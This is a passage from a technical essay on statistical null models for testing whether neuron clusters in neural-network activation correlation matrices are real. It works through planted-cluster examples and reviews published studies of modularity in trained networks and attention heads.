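The strength-preserving null keeps only the part of the correlations' variance that differences in strength explain. If 1,000 neurons all have the same strength, and their correlations have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the null gives every pair an expected correlation of 0.05. With 100,000 tokens, the correlations in the random matrices have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The random matrices have an effective dimension of about 285, compared with 74 for the data.

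Nearly any layer with such correlations would look significantly clustered in this comparison, and so would even a random draw from the HQS null, which has no built-in clusters. Testing against either null can therefore give false positives on matrices drawn from the other, so a layer that passes the strength-preserving test still needs the HQS test.

A researcher could combine the two by drawing fewer columns. In this example, random matrices made from 100 columns would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, as the data do. Each neuron would keep its real strength on average, but strengths would vary more between draws, by about 23 around an average of 50. If differences in strength explain part of the variance, the number of columns, L, should be about 1 divided by the variance they leave unexplained.

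### Fitting larger layers

The original fitting method is slow, and the largest matrix Masuda and colleagues used had 500 variables. The method also often fails when there are fewer samples than variables, because the correlation matrix then has eigenvalues of 0. Masuda and colleagues tried solving the equations for α and β directly, but their algorithms could not find a solution.

Kojaku and Masuda (2019), in *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices*, found a better formulation. Instead of searching over α and β, they search over the expected correlation matrix C itself:

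maximise ln det C, with ones on the diagonal and the same row sums as the real matrix

Here det C is the determinant of C, the product of its eigenvalues. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with ln det C, so the solution is the same null as before. But this version is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

They applied it to export data with about 1,930 variables and 1,400 samples, so it can be fitted with fewer samples than variables. The full analysis, which also built a network from the deviations, took about three hours with 16 processor threads. A layer with 10,000 neurons would take much longer, since the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size.

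Kojaku and Masuda also tested whether a null model should include differences in strength. Their criterion rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra parameters, and the strength-preserving null has one parameter per variable. Among the networks they built from correlations, this null did better than the HQS null and white noise in all five comparisons (two periods of exports, two of US stocks and one of Japanese stocks). For the Japanese stocks, a network built from the inverse correlation matrix with the HQS null did better still. The HQS null used only a single average correlation, so these results show that strengths vary enough to justify the extra parameters, but they do not show whether the data contain clusters.

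They also found that the null often explained strong correlations well. Their network links two products only when the null does not explain their correlation well. In the later export data, the network had 6,834 links, but it left out 93% of the 6,834 strongest correlations. In the earlier period, it left out 56%.

### Keeping all the eigenvalues

Eigenvalues describe how many shared signals a layer has and how strong they are, and eigenvectors describe which neurons carry each signal. A spectrum-preserving null keeps the eigenvalues and randomises the eigenvectors, so it tests whether the signals are concentrated in groups of neurons or spread across the layer.

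Bendel and Mickey devised a popular algorithm for this in the 1970s, and Davies and Higham (2000), in *Numerically stable generation of correlation matrices and their factors*, developed a numerically stable version. It takes any list of eigenvalues that are not negative and add up to N:

1. Put the eigenvalues on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix and apply a random rotation in N dimensions. This keeps the eigenvalues but leaves diagonal entries that only average 1.
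2. Pick one diagonal entry above 1 and one below 1.
3. Rotate the matrix in the plane of those two neurons until one of the two entries is exactly 1.
4. Repeat until the whole diagonal is 1.

For example, suppose two diagonal entries are 1.3 and 0.8, and the entry linking them is 0.2. A rotation of about 30 degrees changes the diagonal entries to 1.0 and 1.1 and the linking entry to 0.32. The diagonal entries still add to 2.1, and none of the matrix's eigenvalues change.

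The Python library SciPy includes this algorithm. NAG, which publishes a numerical software library, cautions that the result is only as random as the initial rotation and the choice of pairs. The algorithm therefore may not sample evenly from all correlation matrices with the given eigenvalues.

This null keeps the effective dimension exactly, because that depends only on the eigenvalues. It also keeps the sum of the cubed eigenvalues, and therefore the average product of the three pairwise correlations over all triples of neurons. Counting triangles by this average therefore cannot show that a layer is more clustered than the null.

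It does not keep the mean correlation, which causes a serious problem when there is a global mode. The earlier layer has 1,000 neurons in 50 clusters of 20, with correlations of 0.77 inside clusters and 0.04 between them. Its largest eigenvalue is about 55, and the corresponding eigenvector gives every neuron the same weight. A random rotation replaces this eigenvector with one that has positive weights for about half the neurons and negative weights for the rest, which creates a strong split into two groups.

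The effect is large enough that the test would miss obvious clusters in a layer. If the search subtracts each matrix's own average correlation, the excess correlation adds up to about 13,600 inside the 50 real clusters, compared with about 17,000 for the artificial split in a rotated matrix. These sums leave out the division by T in the formula for Q, because rotation also changes T.

Keeping the leading eigenvector and rotating only the others would fix this. The random matrices would then have the same global mode as the data, and the real clusters would clearly score higher.

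A smooth gradient can still look significantly clustered. In the earlier gradient example, the weights are evenly spread and the search splits the neurons by the sign of their weights. For a given eigenvalue, two real clusters with equal weights of opposite sign give the highest possible score. The even gradient gives 75% of that maximum. This would be significant because the roughly bell-shaped weights in a rotated matrix give only about 64%, with little variation between draws.

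### Sampling activity under chosen constraints

Brain researchers have used a version of this null to compare clusters with gradients, which are patterns that vary smoothly across the brain. *Unbiased and efficient sampling of timeseries reveals redundancy of brain network* (Nanda and Rubinov, 2023) analysed scans of 100 people at rest, with 400 brain regions and 1,200 time points per person. An existing atlas divides these regions into 34 small groups within eight larger networks, such as the visual and attention networks.

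Their method expresses the properties it preserves as linear equations, Ax = b, where x is the data. There are many more data values than equations, so infinitely many data sets satisfy the equations. The method finds the solution with the smallest norm and adds a random combination of the directions that leave Ax unchanged. Every sample then has the chosen properties and is otherwise random.

They tested four sets of constraints. Two kept average correlations between regions, either only inside each of the 34 groups or also between them. The other two kept all the eigenvalues and either one or two leading eigenvectors. They measured how well the maps of seven networks and three gradients in the random data correlated with the real ones:

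| What the random data keep | Constraints | Networks (median) | Gradient 1 | Gradient 2 | Gradient 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlations inside groups | 34 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Average correlations inside and between groups | 595 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| All eigenvalues and one eigenvector | 800 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Keeping a second eigenvector raised the median for networks to 0.94 and gave a median of 0.90 across the gradients.

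The group averages largely reproduce the gradients, and one eigenvector together with the eigenvalues largely reproduces the networks. Nanda and Rubinov conclude that some networks and gradients may be discrete and continuous descriptions of the same thing. They point out that both summarize the same correlation matrix, so any good approximation of it will reproduce both.

This is good evidence that the two descriptions overlap, but it doesn't settle which one is right. It also doesn't test Q, because the maps start from groups that the atlas had already defined and are averages over 100 people, which cancels much of the random part of each sample. The eigenvector results also depend on preprocessing. They became considerably worse when Nanda and Rubinov didn't remove the global signal, whereas keeping the averages within and between groups worked about equally well either way.

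Anyone using the method for neurons should also check the diagonal. As Nanda and Rubinov describe it, rotating the remaining eigenvectors does not force the diagonal entries to be 1, so the result is, strictly speaking, a covariance matrix. Rescaling it gives a correlation matrix but slightly changes the eigenvalues.

### How much a null should keep

Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* argues that null models should be demanding. It distinguishes strawman models, which leave out known features of the data, from benchmark models, which include all the important ones. If a supposed discovery follows from a known feature, a test against a strawman that lacks that feature will nearly always be positive, and the researcher will have explained the same feature twice.

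Rubinov illustrates this with an invented brain network and a "controllable core", a group of regions that can be activated with little stimulation. The core scores 3.02. Random networks that keep each region's number of connections have a median score of 2.72, so the core looks significant (p < 0.01). When the random networks also keep the modules, their median rises to 3.00 and the core is no longer significant (p = 0.36).

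The problem seems to be common. Rubinov searched ten journals for studies published between 2014 and 2018 and judged that 56% (uncertainty interval 48% to 64%) of those with a suitable network model contained at least one such circular analysis. The exact share is debatable because it depends on one person's judgement of what counts as known and redundant.

Rubinov argues that strict null models block false discoveries, and that new discoveries should get harder as knowledge grows. This is a reply to the objection that such models favour old knowledge and block new discoveries. The reply is convincing when separate evidence supports the features in the benchmark. Rubinov's benchmark includes modules because research on the evolution and development of the brain supports them, and the test is about something other than modules.

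The argument is much weaker when the question is whether the clusters exist, because a null that keeps the clusters cannot test for them. Keeping properties that clusters help to produce causes a less obvious version of this problem. Clusters raise the strengths of their members, and several clusters usually produce several large eigenvalues, so a null that keeps the strengths or the eigenvalues also keeps part of the evidence for the clusters.

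Suppose 100 of 1,000 neurons correlate at 0.5 with one another, and every other correlation is 0. These 100 neurons form a very clear cluster. Each has a strength of 49.5, and all other neurons have a strength of 0. The strength-preserving null therefore gives an expected correlation of about 0.43 between members of the cluster, which leaves only 0.07 of the original 0.5. The best Q is 0.82 with a uniform expected correlation but only about 0.24 with this null. With many tokens, the remaining correlation would still be significant, but in a short recording or with a weaker cluster it might not be.

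The loss depends on how well a neuron's cluster predicts its strength. In the layer with 50 equal clusters, all neurons have the same strength, so the null removes nothing from the clusters. It removes more when clusters differ in size or when there is only one. Ordinary modularity, whose expected values also depend on the strengths, has a similar weakness. Masuda and colleagues report in their review that these expected values do worse than a uniform expected correlation on benchmark problems with clusters of different sizes.

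Phase randomisation, an extreme case, splits each neuron's record into waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount. If every neuron gets the same shifts, all pairwise correlations stay the same. Nanda and Rubinov rejected this version because it keeps all the network and gradient structure they wanted to test. If each neuron gets its own shifts, the correlations between neurons disappear and the null becomes very easy to exceed.

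A result that is significant against the HQS null but not the strength-preserving null is therefore ambiguous. The neurons may look clustered because some follow a shared signal more closely, or they may have high strengths because they belong to a real cluster. The correlation matrix alone may not distinguish these explanations. In the example with one shared signal, the 500 strongly driven neurons fit both.

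## What the test detects when the clusters are known

Real data are a poor check on whether the test works, because nobody knows the true clusters in a real layer. It is better to build correlation matrices with known clusters and see whether the test finds them. The three layers below each have 1,000 neurons. Their figures come from the HQS formulas and standard approximations for large random matrices, not from published simulations, and assume enough tokens for sampling noise to be negligible.

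### Ten groups of 100 neurons

Suppose the neurons form ten groups of 100, with correlations of 0.3 inside groups and 0 between them. About 9.9% of pairs of neurons share a group, so the correlations have a mean e of 0.0297 and a variance of 0.00804. The HQS null then has (1 − 0.0297²)/0.00804 = 124.3 hidden dimensions, rounded down to D = 124.

Each group gives the correlation matrix an eigenvalue of 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The other 990 eigenvalues are 0.7.

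The HQS null multiplies a 1,000 by 124 table of random numbers by its transpose. The numbers have a variance b of 0.00781. If their mean were 0, the non-zero eigenvalues of the product would lie between b(√N − √D)² and b(√N + √D)², or between 3.3 and 14.3. But their mean is positive, which adds the same constant to every number in the table. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that a simple pattern like this produces a separate large value only if it is stronger than a certain threshold. Here it is well above the threshold, and the extra eigenvalue is about

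(eN + bN)(eN + bD)/(eN) = 37.5 × 30.7/29.7 = 38.8

The largest eigenvalue is therefore higher in the null than in the data, so comparing only that eigenvalue would miss ten obvious groups. The groups show up in the second eigenvalue, which is 30.7 in the data and about 14.3 in the null.

Q also detects the clusters. The ten groups score 0.87 when the average correlation is used as the expected value for every pair. After that average is subtracted from a typical null matrix, the largest eigenvalue is about 20.3. A cluster of k neurons can add at most k times this eigenvalue to the sum in the formula for Q, so no division of such a matrix can score more than about 20.3 × 1,000/30,700 = 0.66.

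### A hundred groups of ten neurons

Suppose the neurons form 100 groups of ten, with correlations of 0.5 inside groups and 0 between them. These clusters are even clearer, because each neuron correlates with only nine of the other 999.

The correlations have a mean of 0.0045 and a variance of 0.00223, which gives the null 448 dimensions. The data have 100 eigenvalues of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. In the null, the positive mean produces an eigenvalue of about 8.2, and the largest of the others is about 6.2. The two largest eigenvalues are therefore higher in the null than in the data, and a test on either would miss the groups.

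More tokens would not help, because all 100 eigenvalues are already far above the Marchenko-Pastur edge of 1.21 for 100,000 tokens, yet they are typical for correlations of this size.

The same reasoning gives an approximate rule for a layer with many groups of n neurons, correlated at r inside groups and 0 between them:

1. Each group has an eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)r.
2. The mean correlation is close to 0 and the variance is about r²n/N, so the null has about N/(r²n) dimensions.
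3. Apart from any eigenvalue produced by the mean, the null's eigenvalues reach about (1 + √(N/D))², which is 1 + 2r√n + r²n.
4. The groups stand out if (n − 1)r is greater than 2r√n + r²n. Dividing both sides by rn gives the condition

r < 1 − 2/√n − 1/n

| Neurons per group | Highest detectable correlation inside groups |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.79 |

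The second step rounds n − 1 up to n, which matters for small groups. Without the rounding, the condition is r < 1 − 2/√(n − 1), and the limit on r for groups of ten is 0.33 instead of 0.27. Groups of five or fewer never stand out, with or without the rounding.

The condition is an upper limit on r, so stronger clusters are harder to detect with this test. Doubling r doubles the amount by which each group's eigenvalue exceeds 1, but it also quadruples the variance of the correlations, which leaves the null with a quarter as many dimensions. For large r, the null's eigenvalues grow faster than the groups' eigenvalues.

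The earlier layer with 50 clusters of 20 neurons, correlated at 0.77 inside clusters and 0.04 between them, also fails this test. Apart from the global mode, its largest eigenvalues are about 14.8, compared with 16.5 in the null.

### How other statistics find the small groups

A large eigenvalue requires many neurons to share a signal. A group of ten neurons can't have an eigenvalue above 10, even if all ten are identical. Q adds up the evidence from all the groups, so it doesn't have this limit.

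The 100 groups have a Q of 0.81. By a rough calculation, the best Q in a null matrix is about 0.4, even though the null has some larger eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of a null matrix overlap, so each neuron contributes to many of them, but a division can place it in only one cluster. In the planted layer, each large eigenvalue comes from a separate group, so a single division captures all 100.

Triangles, or triples of neurons, also reveal the groups. The planted layer has 12,000 triples in which all three neurons belong to the same group. The three correlations in each of these triples multiply to 0.125, so the products add up to 1,500. In the null, the products over all triples add up to about 865, and this sum varies by at most a few percent between draws. Even the eigenvalues reveal the groups if the researcher counts the large ones instead of looking only at the largest. The planted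 layer has 100 eigenvalues above 5, while the null has about 27.

The histogram of correlations is the simplest check. The data have 4,500 pairs at 0.5 and all the others at 0. The null's correlations form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.047, and the highest is typically around 0.23, so the null doesn't reproduce the data's second peak at 0.5.

The second peak can also appear when the neurons don't form separate clusters. Suppose each neuron is an equal mixture of two of about 370 independent signals, and each signal drives five or six neurons. Two neurons that share one signal correlate at 0.5, and two that share none correlate at 0. If no two neurons share both signals, the histogram is almost the same as before, but the groups overlap. The triangle products now add up to only about 670, below the null's 865, so the triangles distinguish the two layers even though the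 histogram cannot.

### One shared signal and no groups

In the last layer, every neuron follows the same signal, with weights spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The correlation between two neurons is the product of their weights. The correlations have a mean of 0.16 and a variance of 0.0199, and the null has 48 dimensions.

A search that uses 0.16 as the expected correlation puts the 634 neurons with weights above 0.29 into one cluster and leaves every other neuron on its own. The boundary is as arbitrary as the one in the earlier gradient example, but the division has a Q of 0.35, compared with roughly 0.2 in the null, so the cluster would be significant under the test.

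This is the same kind of false positive that Masuda and colleagues found in their five fitted matrices. It occurs because strengths vary more in the layer (standard deviation about 92) than in the null (about 50).

The next table compares the three layers. Each cell gives the value for the layer, followed by the value for a typical HQS matrix.

| Statistic | Ten groups of 100 | 100 groups of ten | One signal, no groups |
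| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest eigenvalue | 30.7 / 38.8 | 5.5 / 8.2 | 214 / 180 |
| Second eigenvalue | 30.7 / 14.3 | 5.5 / 6.2 | below 1 / 26 |
| Best Q | 0.87 / at most 0.66 | 0.81 / about 0.4 | 0.35 / about 0.2 |
| Sum of triangle products | 43,700 / 18,500 | 1,500 / 865 | 1.6 million / 1.0 million |

The largest eigenvalue is wrong for every layer, the second eigenvalue only for the small groups, and Q and the triangles only for the shared signal.

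If Q is high but the second eigenvalue isn't, the layer could therefore contain many small groups or just neurons of different strengths. A strength-preserving null can distinguish these cases. All neurons in the small groups have the same strength, so their Q stays at 0.81 under this null, but the null accounts for nearly all of the correlations in the shared-signal layer.

### SigClust

Statisticians have developed general tests for whether clusters are real. One of the best known is SigClust, short for Statistical Significance of Clustering, which asks whether the data could have come from a single multivariate normal distribution. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the procedure:

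1. Split the observations into two clusters and calculate the cluster index, which is the variation within the clusters divided by the total variation. A lower index means tighter clusters.
2. Estimate the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.
3. Simulate many data sets from one normal distribution with those eigenvalues.
4. Split each simulated data set in the same way and calculate its index. The p value is the share of simulated indices that are at least as low as the real one.

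To cluster neurons, a researcher would treat each neuron as an observation and each token as a variable. When the mean correlation is near 0, the HQS null also draws the neurons from a single normal distribution, but one with the same spread in each of its D directions. SigClust keeps the data's eigenvalues, so it is closer to the spectrum-preserving null.

Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible index for a single normal distribution is 1 − (2/π) × λ₁/Σλ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and Σλ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. This means the best split explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in the direction where the data vary most. The formula can be used to estimate what SigClust would do with the three layers.

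In the layer with ten large groups, putting five groups on each side explains all of the variance in one such direction. For data simulated from a normal distribution, the best split explains 64%. With only 1,000 neurons, chance raises that to roughly 80%, so SigClust should still detect the groups. With 100 small groups, so many directions are equally strong that chance raises it to roughly 120% of the true variance, and SigClust would miss the groups. In the shared-signal layer, the weights are spread evenly, and splitting them down the middle explains 75% of the variance. This is more than the 64% for a normal distribution, so SigClust would probably report clusters that aren't there.

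Huang and colleagues acknowledge this last behaviour. SigClust is designed to reject data spread evenly over a disc, for example, because it defines a single cluster as a normal distribution. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) calls SigClust unsuitable for data that aren't normal and proposes a null distribution that only needs to have a single peak. This null would be a fairer comparison for a smooth gradient.

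The test can also give a non-significant result when a division is useful. Huang and colleagues tested two breast cancer subtypes, luminal A and luminal B, and all three versions of SigClust gave p values of 0.89 or higher. They interpret the two subtypes as parts of one stretched distribution that contains a clinically important division.

SigClust's results also depend heavily on how researchers estimate the eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with a single cluster, 100 observations and 1,000 variables. One eigenvalue was 100 and the others were 1. The original method gave a p value below 0.05 in all 100 data sets, while the combined method they recommend did so in none. Activation matrices usually have far more tokens than neurons, so the same problem could arise with them.

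Splitting the data in two also limits the test when one group is much smaller than the other. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) reports that conventional SigClust could not validate a division of kidney cancer data into outliers and the rest.

### The gap statistic

The gap statistic estimates how many clusters there are. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data from a null distribution. For k clusters, the statistic is

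Gap(k) = average of log W_k in the null data − log W_k in the real data

where W_k is the sum of squared distances from the cluster centres. If each neuron's outputs have a mean of 0 and a vector length of 1, the squared distance between two neurons is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation. W_k can therefore be calculated from the correlation matrix. In the layer with 100 small groups, it falls from 994.5 for one cluster to 450 for the correct 100.

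The usual rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for simulation error. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard R function draws its null data uniformly from a box whose sides, by default, follow the main directions of variation in the data. The box roughly preserves the data's range in each direction, but it is not designed to preserve the correlation distribution. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that the clusters exceed what the correlations alone would produce.

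The method also has trouble with the kind of data a layer provides. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated two clusters in 100 dimensions. The gap kept rising as they fitted more clusters, so the rule never gave a number of clusters. In two dimensions, the method detected two well-separated clusters only if the larger had fewer than about six times as many points as the smaller.

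Changing the null distribution does not always help. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) tried three null models with many clustering algorithms. Many of the algorithms estimated one cluster even though the data sets contained several.

### Practical rules for testing a layer

The most important rule is still to rerun the search on every null matrix, with the same algorithm, settings and number of restarts as for the real data. Applying the 100 planted groups to an HQS matrix instead would give a Q of about 0, give or take 0.001, while a search on the same matrix would find a Q of about 0.4.

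The researcher should choose the statistic before looking at the results. Trying four independent statistics at the usual 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and the table above shows how easily different statistics can disagree. The choice should depend on the kind of clusters expected. The second eigenvalue suits a few large groups, and Q suits many small ones. The researcher can check the choice by planting clusters of the expected size and strength in simulated data and seeing whether the test finds them. To use several statistics, the researcher can divide the 5% by the number of tests.

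Another useful check is whether the clusters reappear on new inputs. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, split the observations into a training set and a test set and cluster each separately. For every test cluster, they calculate the share of its pairs of observations that the training clusters also put together. The lowest of these shares is the prediction strength, and they recommend the largest number of clusters for which it is above 0.8 or 0.9.

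For neurons, the natural version is to split the tokens. The researcher clusters all the neurons on one half of the text and again on the other half, then counts the pairs of neurons that stay together. The halves should contain different passages, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as new data. A stricter version leaves out a whole type of text, such as computer code. Tibshirani and Walther describe a similar approach in genetics, where researchers left out one experimental condition, clustered the genes, and then checked how similar the genes in each cluster were under that condition.

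Stable clusters can still be artificial. In the shared-signal layer, 100,000 tokens would be enough to measure each correlation to within about 0.003. If the data were split into two halves of that size, the boundary would fall in almost the same place in both, and nearly all neurons would stay on the same side of it. The held-out test therefore protects against sampling noise and clusters that depend on one set of texts, but it can't replace the comparison with a null model.

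Finally, the researcher should report the size of the excess as well as the p value. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) notes that when clusters are strong, there may be no simulated data set that matches them. Their p values are then all 0 and can't be used to compare their strength. With 1,000 null matrices, all three layers above, including the one with no groups, would probably have a higher Q than any null matrix.

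The average correlations inside and outside the clusters are more informative. In the layer with small groups, they are 0.5 and 0. In the shared-signal layer, the average is 0.30 inside the large cluster, 0.08 between its members and the other neurons, and 0.02 among those others. A single shared signal produces this pattern, in which the average between the two sets (0.08) is roughly the square root of the product of the averages within them.

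## What studies of artificial networks have compared their clusters with

No published study seems to have tested clusters in an artificial network's activations against the HQS null or a strength-preserving null. A search for such work turns up Masuda and colleagues, who used data from a questionnaire, brain scans and stock returns. Researchers have instead compared their clusters with untrained networks, shuffled weights, shuffled labels or randomly chosen neurons. These comparisons rule out some explanations, but none can show that the clusters exceed what correlations of the same size would produce.

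### Small networks trained on handwritten digits

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The networks differed in regularisation, the steps in training that discourage large weights or reliance on single neurons. Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, which left 249.

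They measured the similarity of two neurons in four ways:

- the covariance of their outputs across test images, ignoring its sign
- how similarly they respond to small changes in the pixels
- how similarly they affect the network's output
- how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the other

The four measures each had a raw and a rescaled version, for a total of eight. The rescaled covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. For each version, the study searched for the division into clusters with the highest modularity (Q), using the standard formula. It repeated this for 500 untrained networks.

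Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it raised Q more than any other form of regularisation, especially for the two measures based on how neurons respond to images, while the number of clusters hardly changed. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons in each cluster behave like near copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in for another, and that this has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

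Stronger correlations alone should also raise Q. Neurons that are near copies of each other have correlations of almost 1, and correlations that strong must form complete groups, as in the earlier six-neuron example. Comparing each network with random matrices matched to its correlations would show how much of the dropout effect this explains.

The search usually found between two and six clusters in trained networks, and mostly found similar numbers in untrained ones. Lange and colleagues therefore attribute the number of clusters to MNIST rather than to learning.

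Clusters based on how neurons respond to images also had little in common with clusters based on how neurons affect the output. This was already true in untrained networks, and training reduced the difference only slightly.

Lange and colleagues themselves doubt that the ordinary formula for Q suits this purpose. The formula comes from the study of networks in which links form at random, and they say it is not obvious that the same kind of null model applies to neurons with similar functions. They leave open how much similarity should count as surprising.

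### What an untrained network controls for

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same inputs. If both have equally clear clusters, training is not needed to explain them. This can happen because random layers can pass on groups already present in the input, as the spectral studies of untrained layers found.

But training usually changes the correlation distribution, and comparison with an untrained network does not control for that. Suppose the correlations among 1,000 neurons have a mean of 0.05 before and after training, but their standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Suppose also that both correlation matrices are random draws from the HQS null, so neither has built-in clusters. With the average correlation as the expected value, the best Q would still be more than three times as high after training, because maximizing Q takes advantage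 of chance differences between correlations, and those differences are larger in the trained layer.

The same problem affects comparisons between stages of training. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) calculates modularity for 20 successive graphs of activation patterns and finds many strong positive correlations with training accuracy, particularly in later layers. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Modularity could also rise just because the neurons' activity becomes more strongly correlated.

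A better design would compare both the trained and the untrained network with their own random matrices. The researcher would subtract the average random Q from each network's real Q, then compare the two differences. This would separate training's effect on the size of the correlations from its effect on their arrangement.

### Shuffled weights

The nearest published parallel to a distribution-preserving null uses weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, linking neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. They divided this graph into 12 clusters and calculated the n-cut, which is the share of each cluster's total link weight that goes to other clusters, summed over all clusters. Twelve completely separate clusters would score 0, and a random division would score about 11.

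They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and ran the same clustering on every shuffled network. This keeps each layer's weight distribution, including the number of zeros, but randomises which neurons the weights connect. Simple shuffling works well for weights because they have no equivalent of the transitivity bound, so any table of numbers is a possible weight matrix.

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Dropout made these networks easier to divide, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffles. L1 and L2 penalties, which push weights towards 0, lowered the n-cut before pruning but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffles. These penalties change the weight distribution, and an uneven distribution makes almost any network easier to divide.

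Filan and colleagues trained larger image-recognition networks, of the VGG design, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, and then pruned them by removing most of their weights. Without other regularisation, the pruned networks were easier to divide into clusters than untrained networks, but typically no easier than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. A researcher who compared them only with untrained networks would have credited training with clusters that the weight distribution can explain. Pruned networks trained with dropout, however, were easier to divide than their shuffled copies.

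All six networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, were also more clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues used 100 shuffles for these networks and report that the networks were reliably more clusterable than 99 of them.

They also tested the method on a task that should encourage separate computations. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. Other networks saw two examples of the same digit and only had to identify it. The networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, though not in absolute terms. This is some evidence that clusterability relative to shuffles reflects separate computations within the network.

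With 50 shuffles, the tests cannot give a p value below about 0.02. With L2 regularisation, some networks had an n-cut near 0 because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above 0, so their L2 results leave out the most extreme cases.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four clusters and 320 shuffles. All the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST clustered better than every shuffle, as did about two thirds of those trained on MNIST and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10. The paper nevertheless describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

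None of this settles whether clusters in activations are surprising, because these graphs never directly link two neurons in the same layer, whereas a correlation matrix for one layer contains only same-layer pairs.

### Attention heads in Transformer Connectomics

Li, Han and colleagues (*Transformer Connectomics*, 2026) applied methods from brain research to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They define a head's activity at each token as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In their main analysis, they remove the part of this activity that varies with the length of the residual stream vector, much as brain researchers remove a global signal. They then correlate the heads' activity, set negative correlations to 0 and run the Louvain algorithm.

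The search uses the ordinary formula for Q, although Masuda and colleagues warn that applying methods for ordinary networks directly to correlation matrices gives biased results. Li and colleagues also try 16 values of a resolution setting, γ, which multiplies the expected values, and say they chose the division with the highest score. Raising γ can only lower the best score, so this rule would always choose the smallest value, 0.5. At that setting, putting all heads into one cluster scores 0.5. They report a Q of 0.176 for one model, which suggests that they compared ordinary Q values instead.

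Li and colleagues analysed 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on about 49,000 tokens. By design, the heads in each layer form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share some of their weights. Li and colleagues predicted in advance that the clusters would reflect these groups. They measured purity, the share of a group's heads that are in the group's most common cluster. Purity averaged 0.795 (about 3.2 of the four heads), compared with 0.685 (about 2.7) when they shuffled the group labels within each layer. The average absolute correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups in the same layer. None of 10,000 shuffles produced differences this large.

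This is convincing evidence that heads with shared weights behave alike. But the shuffles move only the labels and leave every correlation and cluster unchanged, so they cannot test whether the clusters are surprising. Clusters can match labels even when the data contain no separate groups. If all heads followed one shared signal, and heads with shared weights followed it about equally strongly, most sets of these heads would each fall on one side or the other of the arbitrary boundary between strong and weak heads, and purity would be well above the shuffled average.

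For GPT-2 Small, an older model with 144 attention heads, the clusters were compared with a circuit that earlier research had identified. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It contains 26 heads in seven roles. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well a head's cluster predicts its role, on a scale from 0 to 1.

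| | Raw correlations | Adjusted correlations | Shuffled roles | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMI | 0.41 | 0.37 | about 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.81 | about 0.66 | 0.70 |

The p values against shuffled roles were between 0.0003 and 0.006. With 26 heads, a purity of 0.81 means that 21 heads were in the main cluster for their role, compared with about 17 after shuffling.

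Depth could explain part of this result. Heads with different roles sit at different depths (those that copy the final name, for example, are in the last few layers), and heads in the same layer tend to correlate strongly. Clusters that only followed the layers would therefore still match the roles better than shuffled labels do. Shuffling labels within layers, as in the Llama test, would control for this, but with only 26 heads, each layer would have few labels to shuffle.

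The last column comes from a GPT-2 with random weights that processed the same text. This model is also the paper's only comparison for Q, which was 0.176 in the trained model and 0.008 in the random one. The architecture and the text therefore do not produce the clusters without training. But the random model's Q could be near 0 even if its correlations were strong. With random weights, a head spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, so its output is an average that probably shrinks as the passage gets longer. If all heads do this, they all correlate with one another and do not form separate clusters. The comparison therefore cannot show whether 0.176 is high for a matrix with the trained model's correlations.

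### Phase randomisation and edge swapping

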